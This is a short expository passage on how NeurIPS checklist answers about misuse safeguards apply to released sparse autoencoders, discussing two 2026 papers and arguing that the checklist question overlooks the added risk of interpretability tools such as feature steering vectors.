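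Researchers who submit papers to the machine learning conference NeurIPS must report on a checklist what safeguards they have put in place for data or models with a high risk of misuse. Two recent papers show how authors may answer this question for interpretability tools. Both concern sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features from a model's activations without labels. Each feature has a readout that measures how active it is and a direction that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activation. That direction is a candidate steering vector, so publishing a trained sparse autoencoder also publishes one for every feature.

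Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, released trained sparse autoencoders for three language models. They said the question about safeguards didn't apply, because the models were small to medium-sized and the autoencoders had "no demonstrated dual-use risk". This is a weaker claim than saying there is no risk, and how much it tells us depends on whether anyone has looked for one.

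Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, gave the same answer because they released only research code. They foresaw no direct harm, since their method works on already public models and, in their view, enables no new harmful uses. They also ran experiments that steer a model with the features their method finds.

These two papers were chosen for convenience, so they can't represent the field, and neither releases a probe. Their answers are reasonable given the question, whose examples of risky releases are language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The risk from an interpretability tool lies in what it would add for someone who already has the model, which the question doesn't cover.
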